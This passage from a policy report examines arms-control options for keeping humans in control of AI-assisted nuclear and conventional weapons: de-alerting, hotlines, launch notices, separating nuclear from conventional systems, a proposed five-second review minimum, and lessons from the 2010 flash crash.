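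Most of the follow-up in 2026 has come from states without nuclear weapons and from UN bodies. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members include the five largest nuclear powers, failed to address AI and nuclear weapons. In December the 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of these weapons, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026).

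The UN's disarmament research institute has had more success getting them to take part. It opened a centre on military AI in the summer with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and planned to launch a forum there in October. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes the institute's head, Robin Geiss, as vague about what the initiative will do.

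### How long the human will have

The preamble of resolution 80/23 expresses concern about "shortened action and response windows", but neither the four paragraphs that follow nor any of the other commitments set a minimum time.

| Commitment | Protects the decision | Protects the information | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | None |
| France and Britain | Yes | Yes, through human involvement | None |
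| US law, 2024 | Only the carrying out of it | Only the validation of orders | None |
| Resolution 80/23 (not binding) | Yes | Yes, through oversight of NC3 | None |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | A person must be "involved" | No | None |

In the earlier crisis example, a leader with time to check a second sensor would wait, while one who had to act on the satellite alarm alone would launch. A person decides in each case, so both governments would have kept their promise.

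A government can decide not to launch until a warhead has exploded, or arrange its forces so that nobody could launch before then. It cannot simply promise its leader more time, because the enemy chooses where to fire from.

### Taking missiles off high alert

De-alerting is a reversible physical change to a weapon that makes it slower to launch. Crews can put a heavy barrier over a silo, disable the firing switch, remove a battery or guidance unit, or store the warhead elsewhere. Some proposals aim for a delay of at least 24 hours, compared with the seven minutes an American president would have to decide whether to launch.

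De-alerting removes the option of launching on warning. If a false alarm shows missiles 30 minutes away but a country's own missiles cannot leave their silos for a day, its leader has no launch decision to make. Long before the crews are ready to launch, it will be clear that nothing has exploded.

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days by taking Soviet bombers and 503 missiles off alert. Neither waited for a treaty. But both leaders were easing tension at the end of the Cold War, and Bush's missiles were already due for retirement.

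A missile that cannot leave its silo for a day cannot escape a real attack, so retaliation would depend on submarines and mobile launchers. The United States could accept this fairly easily, but China is less sure that enough of its missiles would survive and is moving in the opposite direction.

De-alerting also creates a risk that one country will fall behind another in readying its missiles. If two countries each need 24 hours to make their missiles ready, and one secretly starts six hours early, only its missiles will be able to fire during those six hours. In a crisis, each side might start early because it expected the other to, much as governments in 1914 feared a rival's head start. The American government uses this argument to defend keeping its missiles ready. The argument is strong if silo missiles make up most of a country's force, but weak if the country has enough submarines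 at sea to retaliate anyway.

Survivable forces also make verification easier, because inspectors need only detect large-scale cheating. Suppose a country has 400 de-alerted silos and inspectors visit 20 at random each day. If the country has secretly restored 40 missiles to alert, the inspectors have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one on the first day. If it has restored only four, the chance is 19 per cent, but four missiles could not disarm an opponent with submarines at sea.

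Submarines are much harder to include in such agreements. Two governments could agree to keep them far from each other's coasts, which might double a missile's 15-minute flight time. But neither could verify compliance without locating the other's submarines, and submarines that an enemy can locate are no longer a secure way to retaliate.

### Hotlines and launch notices

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese statement gave few details.

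A hotline gives governments more information but no more time, and the side receiving a message may not believe it. Suppose an innocent government would phone to deny an attack 90 per cent of the time, and an attacker would make the same call half the time, hoping for a delay. In the crisis example, the call would lower the estimated chance of an attack only from 91 to 85 per cent, whereas a working radar that detects nothing would lower it to 9 per cent. A hotline is more useful in a conventional conflict, which unfolds over hours, because each side can see whether the other does what it said.

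Launch notices are easier to believe because radar crews can compare a missile's path with the announced one. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas. But a notice has to reach the radar crews, and Norway's notice of a 1995 rocket launch did not reach Russia's. India and Pakistan have notified each other of ballistic missile tests since 2005, but their agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos that crashed in Pakistan in 2022. If that launch was an accident, no agreement could have produced advance notice of it.

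Satellites can detect most long-range launches, so a country that failed to give notice would probably be caught. Notices also apply to peacetime tests, so they don't slow anyone down in a war. These are good reasons to adopt them, and probably explain why governments have been more willing to agree to them than to de-alerting.

### Keeping nuclear and conventional systems separate

Separating nuclear from conventional systems makes it easier for each side to interpret the other's actions. If one satellite carries only nuclear orders and another carries only messages for conventional forces, an enemy can attack the second without appearing to prepare for nuclear war. A missile that can carry only a conventional warhead is less alarming than a dual-capable one, if the other side can tell them apart.

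Inspectors can check some of the separation between conventional and nuclear forces. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States converted some of its bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, and Russia had the right to inspect them. The treaty also required visible differences between converted and nuclear-capable aircraft. But inspectors cannot easily see which messages pass through a satellite, or whether software sends data from a "conventional" radar to a nuclear headquarters.

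The bigger obstacle is that separation conflicts with multi-domain integration. Commanders who split their networks may find targets more slowly than a rival with a shared network, and must pay for two sets of equipment. Still, a country can benefit from separation without a treaty, because an opponent who wants to avoid nuclear war has a reason to leave the nuclear system alone. The US Space Force, for example, has planned separate successors to a satellite system that carries both nuclear and conventional messages. But an opponent who wants to disarm the country will know which satellites to attack.

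### Five seconds before firing

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 paper from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a minimum review time for conventional weapons. At least five seconds would have to pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The author, Jacqueline Viteznik, wants Congress to write this into law because current Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but leaves the phrase largely undefined.

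The number comes mainly from studies of drivers who take back control of automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a basic picture of what was happening, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. Viteznik takes the upper limit from research on identifying targets in combat, where ten-second delays in position data made identification significantly worse.

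Neither comparison is close. A driver can look at the road, whereas a weapons operator may see only the display that produced the recommendation. Receiving data ten seconds late also differs from waiting before firing, because an operator who waits can keep receiving fresh data.

The proposed five-second minimum is also short compared with the time operators had when they made the kind of mistakes it is meant to prevent. The Patriot crew that mistakenly shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds according to ARI, though the British account implies about a minute. Viteznik concedes that five seconds would not have solved the problem. According to press reports about Gaza, officers spent around 20 seconds on each recommended target, four times the proposed minimum. A minimum delay can prevent instant approval without giving the operator the independent information needed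 for informed judgement.

The exceptions are sensible but weaken the rule further. Commanders could waive it when they had an operational need, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming rockets and missiles, where any delay could be fatal. The second exception would probably have covered the shot that destroyed the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed they were shooting at an incoming missile.

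The rule would add little delay to strikes on fixed targets. If officers had waited five seconds before approving each of the 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, they would have waited about 18 hours between them. In a battle between fast autonomous systems, five seconds could decide who survives. ARI admits that China or Russia would have an advantage if they fielded systems without the delay. American auditors could check the time stamps on American weapons, but they could not inspect Chinese or Russian software, which an engineer could change in minutes.

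### The five-second pause of 2010

A five-second pause has worked before, on a stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling when an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the "flash crash" in a joint report that September:

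1. At 2.32 p.m. the company started a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and then sold them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.
3. This trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster.
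4. Other buyers withdrew, and the price fell 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.
5. At 2.45 p.m. and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds.
6. Buyers returned. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

The original program kept selling for several minutes after the pause without restarting the fall. The pause seems to have helped by interrupting the loop between the programs and giving other traders a chance to notice that the price was low. It did not protect individual companies' shares, which traded elsewhere and kept falling. Some briefly sold for a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

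A short halt appeals to military planners because, in a flash war between automated weapons, it might let people see that nobody had meant to start it. Paul Scharre has often used the flash crash to explain this danger, but he also points out the analogy's main flaw, which is that war has no referee to call a time-out.

The Chicago exchange could stop every order for the contract at once, so no trader lost ground to a rival by pausing. Two armed forces would each have to stop themselves and hope that the other did too. Let continuing to fight cost w, and let pausing alone cost v, which is larger. If pausing together costs nothing and the other side pauses with probability s, pausing looks better when

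(1 − s) × v < w, or in other words s > 1 − w/v.

With w at 60 and v at 100, a government should pause if the other side is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. If faster weapons raise v, the loss from pausing alone, to 300, that likelihood must exceed 80 per cent. An exchange makes s, the chance that the other side pauses, 100 per cent, but no government can give its enemy that certainty. Speed therefore makes a pause both more valuable and harder to agree on.

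The analogy fails in three other ways. Nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel trades. The exchange had a price that everyone could see and a rule for how fast it could fall, whereas two governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as escalation. And a pause in a battle might let one side reload, whereas the pause in trading brought in buyers who hoped to profit from low prices.

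A government can still break the loop on its own side by intercepting incoming missiles automatically but requiring a person to approve any attack on the ships or aircraft that fired them. It may lose some drones by responding more slowly, but it can know that its own half of the loop is broken without inspecting the enemy's software.
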